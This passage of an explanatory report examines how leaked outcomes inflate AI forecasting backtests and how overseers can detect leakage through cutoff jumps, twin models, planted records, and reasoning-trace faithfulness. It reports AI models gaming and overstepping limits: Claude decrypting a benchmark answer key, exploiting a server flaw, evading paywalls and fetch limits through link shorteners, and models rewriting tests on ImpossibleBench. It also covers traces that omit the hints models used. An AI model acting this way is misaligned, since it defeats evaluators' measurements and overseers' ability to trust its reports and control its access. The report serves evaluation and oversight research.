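In a second probe, the researchers gave models dates on which the Federal Reserve had changed its interest-rate target and asked whether the target rose or fell. Versions of DatedGPT that could not have learned the answers scored 0.79 on 31 of these changes. The researchers could not explain the score and drew no conclusions from the probe. An auditor who assumed a baseline of 0.5 would have wrongly concluded that those versions had already learned the outcomes.

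On the growth question, six of the seven modern models scored higher than the restricted ChronoGPT, even after a correction for seven comparisons. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a date is enough for these models to recall which years were strong. The researchers could not show that the models remembered individual quarters, because few years contained both strong and weak quarters.

They also could not determine whether the small dated models remember anything. If these models do, each fixed version should do better on quarters before its cutoff than on later ones. The ChronoGPT with a 2019 cutoff did the opposite, scoring 0.51 on the 79 quarters it could have learned about and 0.70 on the 21 it could not. None of the differences was statistically significant. The modern models' lead over the ChronoGPT with a 2024 cutoff was also not significant after correction for multiple comparisons,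 so it is unclear whether the modern models remember more than a small model with access to the same years.

The probes also did not establish that memory improved any forecast. When the researchers used each model's reading of Federal Reserve documents to forecast growth, the models that could know the outcome had errors at most 3.4% lower than the restricted model's. The test covered only 50 quarters, too few to reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 9%.

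## How much of a forecasting score is due to leaked outcomes?

When an audit suggests that a model had learned some outcomes, the tester still has to decide how much to discount its score. Suppose a model averages a Brier score of 0.12 in a backtest. If leaked outcomes lowered that score by 0.005, the tester can ignore them, but if they lowered it by 0.08, the model would have scored 0.20 without them and is a much weaker forecaster than it seems.

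### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. If the model does clearly better on the earlier questions, they tend to blame leakage. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, treats a drop after the cutoff as a sign that the earlier scores may have overstated a model's ability, especially for models with recent cutoffs such as GPT-5.4.

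Zhang and Stadie tried the check on five leading models. They used only questions from ForecastBench's archive that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. They scored each model by how far its Brier score beat the crowd's, then compared the older half of its questions with the newer half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the check would have concluded that answers had leaked into all four.

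The likely cause is recency, since training text that ends in December is a better guide to who is leading an election race in January than in June. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed the check, but its questions covered only about five months. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those same months, none of the gaps was significant, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap had depended mainly on the length of the period the questions covered.

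The check can also miss real exposure, because a model that has seen the material may still have steady scores. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite programming problems from a benchmark on which scores clearly fell after the cutoff. The fall disappeared, although the underlying problems were the same.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 74.4% in earlier periods, which its training text might have covered, and 72.8% in later ones. The paper rightly does not treat this small difference as a limit on contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty.

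### Why more questions do not help

For questions that resolved before the cutoff,

measured error = honest error − inflation.

The honest error is the Brier score the model would have earned from legitimate information alone, and the inflation is the amount by which leaked outcomes lowered it. The tester sees only the measured error, which is the honest error minus the inflation. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are consistent with any inflation from zero to 1 minus the measured error. If the measured error is 0.12, the model may be an excellent forecaster that had no leaked outcomes, or leakage may have lowered its error by 0.88 from 1, the worst possible score.

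More questions would make the estimated average of 0.12 more precise, but they would not narrow this range, because every new score contains the same unknown mixture of inference and leaked outcomes. Similarly, weighing a loaded truck a thousand times gives a precise total, but nobody can work out the weight of the load without knowing what the truck weighs empty.

Scores on questions from after the cutoff contain no leakage, but subtracting them from earlier scores doesn't isolate the effect of leaked outcomes. The model legitimately knew more about the earlier period, so its error there may have been lower even without leakage. If its error is 0.12 on earlier questions and 0.20 on later ones, some or all of the 0.08 difference may come from that legitimate knowledge.

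The top of the range is unrealistic, because a model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. If a tester assumes that the model would have done at least that well without leaked outcomes, the inflation is at most 0.13. That still allows anything from no leakage to leakage that more than halved the model's error, and the scores themselves don't establish the tester's assumption.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has trained on an outcome, its answers cannot reveal what it would have forecast without that training, no matter how it is instructed to ignore later events. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and even a wrong answer may come from a model that remembers the outcome but imitates a forecaster of the time. Retraining the model to forget doesn't solve the problem unless someone can inspect its internals, because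 a model that has forgotten the outcome can give the same answers as one that conceals it.

Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore everything after a given date works only in part. In a test by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, it hardly worked at all. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in various quarters. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010 and 97.6% of the time for earlier ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though that figure covers only about five quarters.

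Lopez-Lira and colleagues also warn against using a few later questions to rule out leakage. Suppose a model gets 75% of a thousand older questions right, and then 15 out of 20 newer ones. Even if its accuracy without leaked outcomes were only 60%, it would get at least 15 of the 20 right about one time in eight. They conclude that testers should rely on data from after the training cutoff or on models trained only up to a chosen date. Zhang and Stadie think backtests are still usable if the tester can find one good outside reference.

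### What a partial memory is worth

A model may have absorbed only part of an outcome, for example from articles suggesting that a deal was close. Zhang and Stadie treat this as a pull toward the truth:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome.

The outcome is 1 or 0, and *w* is the share of it that the model absorbed, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete memory. The pull shrinks the distance between the forecast and the outcome to (1 − *w*) times what it would honestly have been. The Brier score squares that distance, so an honest score of *b*₀ becomes (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The inflation is the difference:

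*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ × *w*(2 − *w*).

Suppose a model would have given a merger a 30% chance without the leak, and the merger happened. That forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. If *w* is 0.5, the leak moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.65, and the score falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. Moving the forecast halfway therefore yields 75% of the improvement that knowing the outcome would.

| Share absorbed (*w*) | Share of the full gain | Honest forecast 30%: new forecast and score | Honest forecast 90%: new forecast and score |
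|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30%, 0.49 | 90%, 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 51%, 0.2401 | 93%, 0.0049 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 65%, 0.1225 | 95%, 0.0025 |
| 1 | 100% | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |

A forecast of 65% isn't confident enough to look leaked, so a tester who searches a backtest for suspiciously confident forecasts would miss this kind of leakage. The last column shows that leakage has little effect on the score when the forecast would have been good without it. The share of questions whose outcomes a model has seen is therefore a poor guide to how much its score has risen.

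The law assumes that leaked information always helps, so it would not describe a model that had read a false report that the merger was off. The bonus for partial memory comes from squaring the error, so it does not appear on pass-or-fail tasks, where a model that recalls the solution half the time gets half the gain of one that always recalls it.

### Finding an outside reference

Testers can avoid leaked outcomes by asking about events that have not happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic statistics before the official figures are published. For a backtest, Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure how much leaked outcomes inflate the score and a third that can only detect the inflation.

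One way to estimate this is to check whether forecasting error jumps at the model's training cutoff, a method statisticians call regression discontinuity. If the cutoff is June 30, the training data should contain about as much background on a merger announced on July 5 as on one announced on June 25, but it can include only the June announcement. Error should rise gradually as the background gets older, so a sudden jump at the cutoff is a sign of leakage.

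The method requires a reliable cutoff date and enough questions close to it. It also measures leakage only at the cutoff, where leakage may be unusually weak. Web collection takes time, so training text may contain few reports of events from the last weeks before the cutoff. Some events that resolve just after the cutoff, such as a lawsuit past closing arguments, are practically settled before it. Both effects make the jump smaller. Estimating inflation over the whole backtest requires another assumption about how error without leakage changes over time.

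The other way is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have learned the outcomes, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff to 0.20 on later ones, while the clean model's rises from 0.17 to 0.22 on the same questions. The clean model's increase of 0.05 estimates the effect of recency. The tested model's increase is 0.08, so the estimated inflation from leaked outcomes is the remaining 0.03. Adding this to 0.12 gives the tested model an adjusted error of 0.15 on the earlier questions.

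The clean model can be a worse forecaster, but recency must affect both models equally. A weak model that makes little use of recent news will get only slightly worse as its knowledge ages. If its error rose by only 0.01, the tester would attribute 0.07 to leakage. A good match is hard to find because a model that is clean on the older questions usually has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge of that period is already less fresh.

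The method that can detect leakage but not measure it is to ask each question in several wordings and average the answers. If an honest forecaster's probabilities are sound, its errors should show no pattern. A partly leaked forecast has moved toward the outcome but not far enough, so high forecasts tend to be too low and low ones too high. This pattern disappears when a model knows the outcome completely, because it makes no errors. Overconfidence produces the opposite pattern, so the tester has to correct for it first. In Zhang and Stadie's trial on real forecasts, the result was significant with one standard correction but not with another, so they treat it as suggestive at most.

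### Planting outcomes in twin models

Researchers can measure leakage directly if they plant it themselves. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models trained from scratch on the same text, except that one model's text also included test questions, each repeated a known number of times. Zhang and Stadie reanalyzed the results for the larger models, which had 8 billion parameters. Among those trained on 500 billion tokens, one copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40.

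Those questions had no dates, so the experiment could not separate leakage from recency. Zhang and Stadie therefore created their own twins by further training two copies of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 95 million tokens. The text included news-style articles about 988 forecasting questions that the original model did not already get confidently right. One twin's articles stated the outcomes. The other's left them out but were otherwise identical, so both twins gained recent knowledge but only the first could learn the answers. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its article.

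The twin trained on the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no articles (−0.003, well within the margin of error). Its Brier score was better by about 0.01 on questions with one article, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. Leakage on this scale can easily change a ranking of forecasters, since the gap between Halawi's system and the human crowds in 2024 was 0.03. But one article among 95 million tokens may matter more than one among the trillions in a model's original training. In *Hubble*, a few copies had more effect when there was less other training text.

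The experiment partly supported the partial-leakage law. Zhang and Stadie estimated *w* from how far the twin's probabilities had moved, and got 0.24 for one article and 0.42 for 64. They sorted the questions into fifths by the other twin's error. With 64 articles, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. The law's predictions fell within the margin of error in seven of the ten groups at the two highest doses. The law overstated the gain in the hardest group, where the twin had absorbed much less of each outcome.

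Sorting by error requires knowing the outcomes, and a large error leaves more room for improvement. Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. With 64 articles, the gains in the three groups were 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053. The smallest gain was in the most uncertain third, where the law predicted 0.127. So a tester who knows only the crowd's forecast can't assume that leakage helped most on the questions that looked hardest.

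The cutoff method did find the planted leakage. The twin that saw the outcomes had a jump of 0.052 at the artificial cutoff, compared with an insignificant 0.012 for the other twin, and neither showed one at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. (The text reports the false-cutoff result as −0.014.)

 The true inflation averaged only 0.024 per question, so the jump overstated it by about a factor of two.

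Much of the excess came from a bias toward "no." The answer was "no" in 83% of the planted articles, and the twin that read them began to favor "no" on all questions. This barely hurt its scores on the older questions, where "no" was usually right, but it did worse on the newer ones, where 36% of the answers were "yes." A jump therefore measures the total effect of contamination at the cutoff, including damage to later forecasts. The usual before-and-after check also distinguished the twins, with gaps of 0.053 and 0.001, so the experiment does not show that the jump is the better test.

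### Results for leading models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff. In a separate test, they compared five models, including Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, with GPT-5, which they had chosen as the best match before seeing the results. All five seemed to do better on older questions, by 0.006 to 0.060, but none had significant positive inflation after the adjustment. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3.5's estimated inflation rose from 0.020 to 0.055, as they had expected from a poor match.

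These results do not rule out leakage. The smallest jump that the cutoff test could be expected to detect 80% of the time ranged from 0.053 for GPT-5.5 to 0.111 for Kimi-K2.6. The planted leakage had produced a jump of 0.052, so the test could easily have missed leakage of that size in any of the four models. The comparison with GPT-5 could also have missed leakage in Qwen. Qwen's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so Zhang and Stadie used July 2025 as the dividing line. Qwen may have learned outcomes from both sides of that date, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out.

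Small samples cause the same difficulty in a study of economic growth forecasts. When Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how much later knowledge improved the forecasts, the sign of the effect depended on whether they left out 2020 or 2021.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie applied the cutoff test to LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated programming problems on which earlier work had documented contamination. Relative to the comparison models, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points higher just before its October 2023 cutoff than just after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher just before its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested, although Claude's result became borderline when the researchers separated easy and hard problems.

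The test worked less well on newer models. The estimate for GPT-5 was −12 points, which Zhang and Stadie attribute to a poor match with the comparison models. They also could not turn GPT-4o's jump into a correction for its whole score. The correction for one version ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the curve they fitted to the later results.

### The jump at GPT-5.5's cutoff

The only significant jump on forecasting questions came from a cleaner comparison, which used forecasts that models had submitted to ForecastBench before the events happened and that therefore could not contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest answers with these archived forecasts from two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 greater in the 90 days before its cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

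The earlier test had found an insignificant 0.034 for the same model and date. Its comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorized many of the same outcomes, which would have hidden some of GPT-5.5's leakage.

The result depends on the cutoff date. OpenAI's page for the model, *GPT-5.5*, gives December 1, 2025. But according to AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's public summary of the training data, the summary gives no exact date for the latest data and does not state whether training on new data continued. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 30 or 60 days later, the jump shrank about as much as expected if the real cutoff was December 1. Moving it earlier left too few questions for a clear answer.

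A gradual change in GPT-5.5's advantage probably doesn't explain the jump, because the trend after the cutoff was far too small. Chance is harder to rule out, because the estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same method found a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, when there was no cutoff. In checks of this archived-forecast method, no jump at a date without a cutoff was larger than 0.048. The whole confidence interval for GPT-5.5's jump is above that, so leakage is the best explanation, but the size of its effect is uncertain. If side effects doubled the jump as they did in the twins, the inflation per question would be closer to 0.04.

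Zhang and Stadie call the result "a contamination footprint, not an accusation." It does not show that OpenAI trained on the benchmark or meant to raise the model's score. Ordinary news articles from November 2025 would be enough to produce it, and the training data of a model with a December cutoff is expected to include them. They became a source of leakage only when testers asked the model to forecast November's events. The result is also an average over many questions, so it cannot be used to tell which of GPT-5.5's forecasts came from memory.

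## How can overseers tell that a model found the answer while working?

When a model searches the web or opens files during a task, its tools can record every request and every page returned. Nobody can make a similar list of what a model remembers from training. With a complete log, an overseer can often find out exactly what the model received, but still has to recognize a leak among ordinary search results and work out whether the model relied on it.

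### Old pages, new rankings

A tester running a backtest usually limits the search tool to pages from before the forecast date. Wrongly dated pages get past that limit, as in the Nobel Prize search described earlier, but a search can leak later information even when the dates are right. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. That article has little to do with January 6 except in light of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. This probably happens because search engines use more recent data to rank old pages.

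In the merger case, a search for one manufacturer might put an obscure old article about the other near the top, because thousands of people later looked up the two names together. An auditor who read the article would find no mention of a merger.

Databases can leak in a similar way. Enron later drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer give the original figures. A model asked to value Enron as of 2000 could therefore receive numbers that no investor had at the time.

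Some testers filter out articles that obviously contain later information. This can still make the model look better than it is, because the filter may remove an updated article whose original version pointed to the wrong outcome, and an honest forecaster would have read that version. A safer method is to save pages as they appear and search that archive with a simple word-matching program, which contains no information about later events, although the search results will be worse.

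### Questions that give away their answers

Sometimes a model can deduce the outcome of a question from the fact that the tester can already score it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which a tester reuses in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the year of the test can deduce that the answer is "no," because nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet. Similarly, if a tester in December 2026 can already score a question about whether two companies will merge by 2030, the companies must have merged, or something must have made a merger impossible.

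At least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset that Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in another benchmark. The effect on scores may be small. If 3.8% of the test questions revealed their answers and were otherwise of average difficulty, answering them perfectly would have improved the Halawi system's Brier score of 0.179 by only about 0.007.

Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that before it happened. Even weak classifiers, programs with little forecasting ability, answered more than 80% of that benchmark's yes-or-no questions correctly.

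A search log can't reveal this leakage because the clue is in the question itself. A model that spots the clue has received leaked information, but it has reasoned rather well and done nothing illicit. Testers can prevent most of the problem by using only questions that they could have resolved by the test date, whichever answer turned out to be correct. Paleka and colleagues concede they have no proof that such flaws inflated published results.

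### Pages that contain the answer

When a benchmark is public, a model with web access may find it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. The researchers distinguished three levels of contamination and built a detector for each.

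| Level | What the search returns | How the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A web address that suggests a copy of the test | Compares the address with a list of known patterns |
| Question context | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer | The question and its answer | Asks another AI model whether the page directly supports the answer |

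The explicit-answer detector caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms on questions that people had also checked by hand.

The main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open system whose steps are all visible. The system's searches turned up the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, and for fewer than 3% of those in MedQA, which is based on the American licensing exam. A suspicious web address alone made little difference to accuracy, and on two of the six sets the system did worse on questions where one appeared. Explicit answers had a much larger effect. On MedQA, the system's working answer was right 8% of the time when it retrieved the leaked answer and 90% of the time one step later. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because steps with no working answer counted as wrong.

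Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure seems to be the gap between the system's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions where no suspicious address appeared. But the detectors found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may just be due to a difference in difficulty between the two groups of questions.

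Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system from Google, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. These pages can have added little to its total score, since it got 99% right with web search and 97% without. It may have memorized some answers in training, which is a separate problem. Another system, Valyu, visited no such pages for the same questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on questions written from PubMed articles.

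### Searching for an answer the model already has

The model may also have settled on its answer before it retrieved a page that appears in the log. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this using BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches. With no search tool and four attempts at each question, one model answered 44.5% correctly. The paper also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the queries started from the model's own guesses rather than from a page it had retrieved.

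Overseers can use the same check. If a model searched for the takeover target by name before any page had mentioned it, the model didn't get the name from the search results. It may have inferred the name, remembered it from training, or read it somewhere before the log began.

Another test is to remove the pages that support the answer and see whether the model still finds it. Failing this test doesn't prove that the model needed those pages. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that six models averaged 26.1% with no search, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection without the supporting pages. The irrelevant results apparently led them away from answers they could have given without searching.

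The paper's solution was to write 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, they scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally hard. A correct answer to a new question almost certainly came from search, at least until models train on text that includes those facts.

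### When a model gets around the rules

Models have also searched for the answers to a test. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an incident summary labeled as AI-generated, describes how Anthropic's model recognized that it was being evaluated on BrowseComp, identified the test and obtained the answers. Anthropic had allowed the model to search the web, but that permission didn't extend to taking answers from the answer key.

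The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's technical report on the model, reports that an improved detection program flagged 11 problems with unintended solutions in the test's multi-agent version, in which several copies of the model work together. The model may not have deliberately searched for the key in all 11, since it can also stumble on a leaked answer. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the model still got 8 right. Its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

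Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that this smaller model also had 11 flagged problems in the same test, but got only 5 right on the re-run. At its overall accuracy of 82%, it would have got about 9 right if those problems had been typical. It may have run into leaks mostly on hard problems, where it had to search longer. Without the re-runs, Anthropic would have known that both models had found unintended solutions, but not how much they had gained from them.

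In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude doing similar things on real websites, some run by government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying. An answer based on that data would have looked like ordinary research.

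Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. The company considered the real-world impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools were reliable. As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so its report shows that unauthorized access happens but not how often.

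An earlier review gives a very rough base rate for illicit access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which it reached the open internet, or about one per 47,000 runs. With prior odds that low, the likelihood ratio of 19 from the merger example would raise the probability of illicit access to only about 0.04%. But the count covers one kind of incident in one kind of test, and a firm whose model can open an unlocked deal folder should start from much higher odds.

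Claude had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages. If a log records only the shortened link, an overseer can't tell which page the model read, and a detector that looks for suspicious addresses will miss that page. A useful log also records the final address and the text that came back.

### Planted items

When the log is incomplete, an overseer can plant items whose contents nobody could infer, then test whether the model knows them. The firm in the merger case could put 20 invented client records in the shared folder, give each a random four-digit reference number, and later ask the model for the numbers.

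An honest guess at one number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. There are 1,140 ways to choose three records out of 20, so the probability of getting three right by luck is about

1,140 × (1 ÷ 10,000)³ ≈ 0.0000000011,

or roughly one in a billion. Suppose a model that had read the folder would get at least three right half the time. The likelihood ratio is then more than 400 million, enough to turn prior odds of 1 to 47,000 into odds of about 9,000 to 1 in favor of access. This evidence doesn't weaken as models improve.

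The calculation assumes one guess per record. With 100 guesses per record, an honest model would get three or more right about one time in a thousand. The numbers must also be truly random, because a model that found a pattern in them could work out the rest.

A correct number shows that the record reached the model, but not that the model broke in, since an employee may have pasted the file into a prompt. If the firm uses different numbers in the folder's copy, the backup and the lawyers' copy, it can at least tell which one leaked.

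Publishers of directories and maps have long planted invented entries to catch copiers. In *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court case, a telephone company had put fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival's. That was good evidence of copying, but the rival still won because copyright did not protect the names and numbers it had copied.

Planting errors in an answer key uses the same idea. People who solve a problem independently often reach the same right answer, so a shared right answer is little evidence of copying. They are much less likely to make the same odd mistake. Suppose a tester plants four wrong answers in the key to a multiple-choice test with four options per question. An honest model that errs on 10% of questions, and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, would match a given planted error about one time in 30. It would match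 all four about once in 810,000 tests. Matches are more likely if the planted errors are common misconceptions, which many honest solvers share.

A capable model that copies from an answer key can correct a wrong answer planted there, though it couldn't correct a random number. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when websites listed a question's answer options in a different order. The agent was sometimes misled at first, then chose the right option after another step or two. A model that doesn't repeat the planted errors may therefore have read the key and checked it.

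Testers can also plant tasks that have no honest solution. In programming benchmarks, automatic tests check whether a model's program meets a written description. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered some of these tests to contradict the description. For one task the correct output was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description and report faulty tests, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut, such as rewriting the test or making its program return 3 for that one input.

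GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set of realistic software repairs, but 2.9% in a set of shorter, competition-style problems. On another version of the short problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests from the models almost eliminated cheating, but also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks.

The models were allowed to read the tests, so passing shows that they misused information, not that they gained illicit access to it. Passing also shows that a model tends to cheat, but not whether it cheated on some other task. But because every pass on an impossible task is known to be cheating, the benchmark can measure how well a detector works. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. So when a monitor finds nothing suspicious in a long and complicated log, that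 is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

A firm that plants records must keep a private list of them, or an employee might act on an invented deal. It must also replace the records once they become public.

A clean result can clear only the sources that contained planted items, and it can miss access even to those. If 5 of the folder's 50 files contain planted records and the model opens three files at random, it will miss all five about 72% of the time. It might also read a planted number and fail to repeat it when asked. If the model found the draft merger agreement in a lawyer's mailbox, where the firm had planted nothing, it could recognize none of the 20 records and still have known about the merger.

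## Can a model's own explanation be trusted to name its sources?

When planted records reveal no illicit access, the compliance officer in the merger case can still read the reasoning trace the model wrote before answering. Suppose the trace mentions the supplier's contract and the cancelled investor day but not a draft agreement. How much this should reassure the officer depends on how often a model that had used the draft would have written the same trace.

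### Hints that change the answer

To measure whether a model's explanation names its sources, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint very probably caused the switch, and count how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

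Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to two models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so an explanation's thoroughness was not a reason to trust it.

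In March 2026 Young published a larger version with 12 open models and 498 questions, or 5,976 attempts for each kind of hint. One hint, which resembles the merger case, began "Through unauthorized access to the answer key database" and then gave an answer. The prompt included an instruction to use that answer. This hint changed the model's answer in 54% of attempts, more often than any other hint.

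| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Data tags on the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

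The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. This roughly indicates how often a model might switch to a particular wrong answer by chance. If chance also accounted for 186 of the 650 switches in the last row, the models acknowledged about half of the switches that were not due to chance, rather than 35.5%. The same correction would barely change the first row.

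Models were most open about stolen answers, which is encouraging. Young suggests that their training may encourage them to flag ethical violations. But this hint was explicitly labelled as stolen, and a draft agreement in a shared folder may carry no such label. The data tags, which gave the answer with no indication of how anyone had obtained it, may be closer to that case.

The models differed widely in how often they acknowledged using hints. Across the five hints in the table, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so 39.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9%. The DeepSeek model acknowledged the unauthorized-access hint 98.1% of the time. Size explained very little of the variation, but in both the DeepSeek and Qwen families the newer model acknowledged hints more often than the older one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews earlier work that disagrees about whether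 larger models' traces are less faithful, and calls the faithfulness of traces a highly unstable signal.

Some of the variation comes from differences in measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the two studies used different standards for what counted as an acknowledgment.

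Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace presented the answer as depending on the hint. A second method searched for keywords first and accepted any mention of the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of traces and the second method in 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor but then presents the answer as the model's own analysis would pass the second test and fail the first. A mention is enough for an officer looking for a leak, because it shows what reached the model, but someone deciding whether to rely on the next forecast needs the stricter test.

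### What silence is worth

Suppose the officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model used the draft, and assumes that a model would never mention a draft it hadn't seen. A mention would then settle whether the model used the draft. How much silence should lower the 20% estimate depends on how often a model that had used the draft would say so.

| Rate of acknowledgment | Where the rate comes from | Silence multiplies the odds by | The 20% suspicion falls to |
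|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all hints | 0.75 | 16% |
| 39.7% | Seed-1.6-Flash, five hints | 0.60 | 13% |
| 79.4% | Twelve models, unauthorized access | 0.21 | 5% |
| 98.1% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, unauthorized access | 0.02 | 0.5% |

On the last row's figures, a model's failure to mention a leak would be good evidence that it hadn't used one. But the hints in these experiments were wrong, and a leaked outcome is right. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models acknowledge leaked outcomes as rarely, an explanation that mentions no leak multiplies the odds that the model used one by at least 0.98, so the officer learns almost nothing from it.

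The hints were also in the prompt, where the model could quote them. A model that remembers an outcome from training has no comparable text to quote. When Li and colleagues told models to ignore later events, nearly all the traces appeared free of later knowledge, but the scores showed that the models had used it.

Traces can mislead even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but their traces were not entirely faithful either. An officer could test for this by asking in one conversation whether the two manufacturers will merge and in another whether they will stay independent.

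The trace is a much better place to look than the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, which gave them little reason to explain themselves. Whatever the cause, a firm loses most of the evidence if it keeps the answers and deletes the traces.

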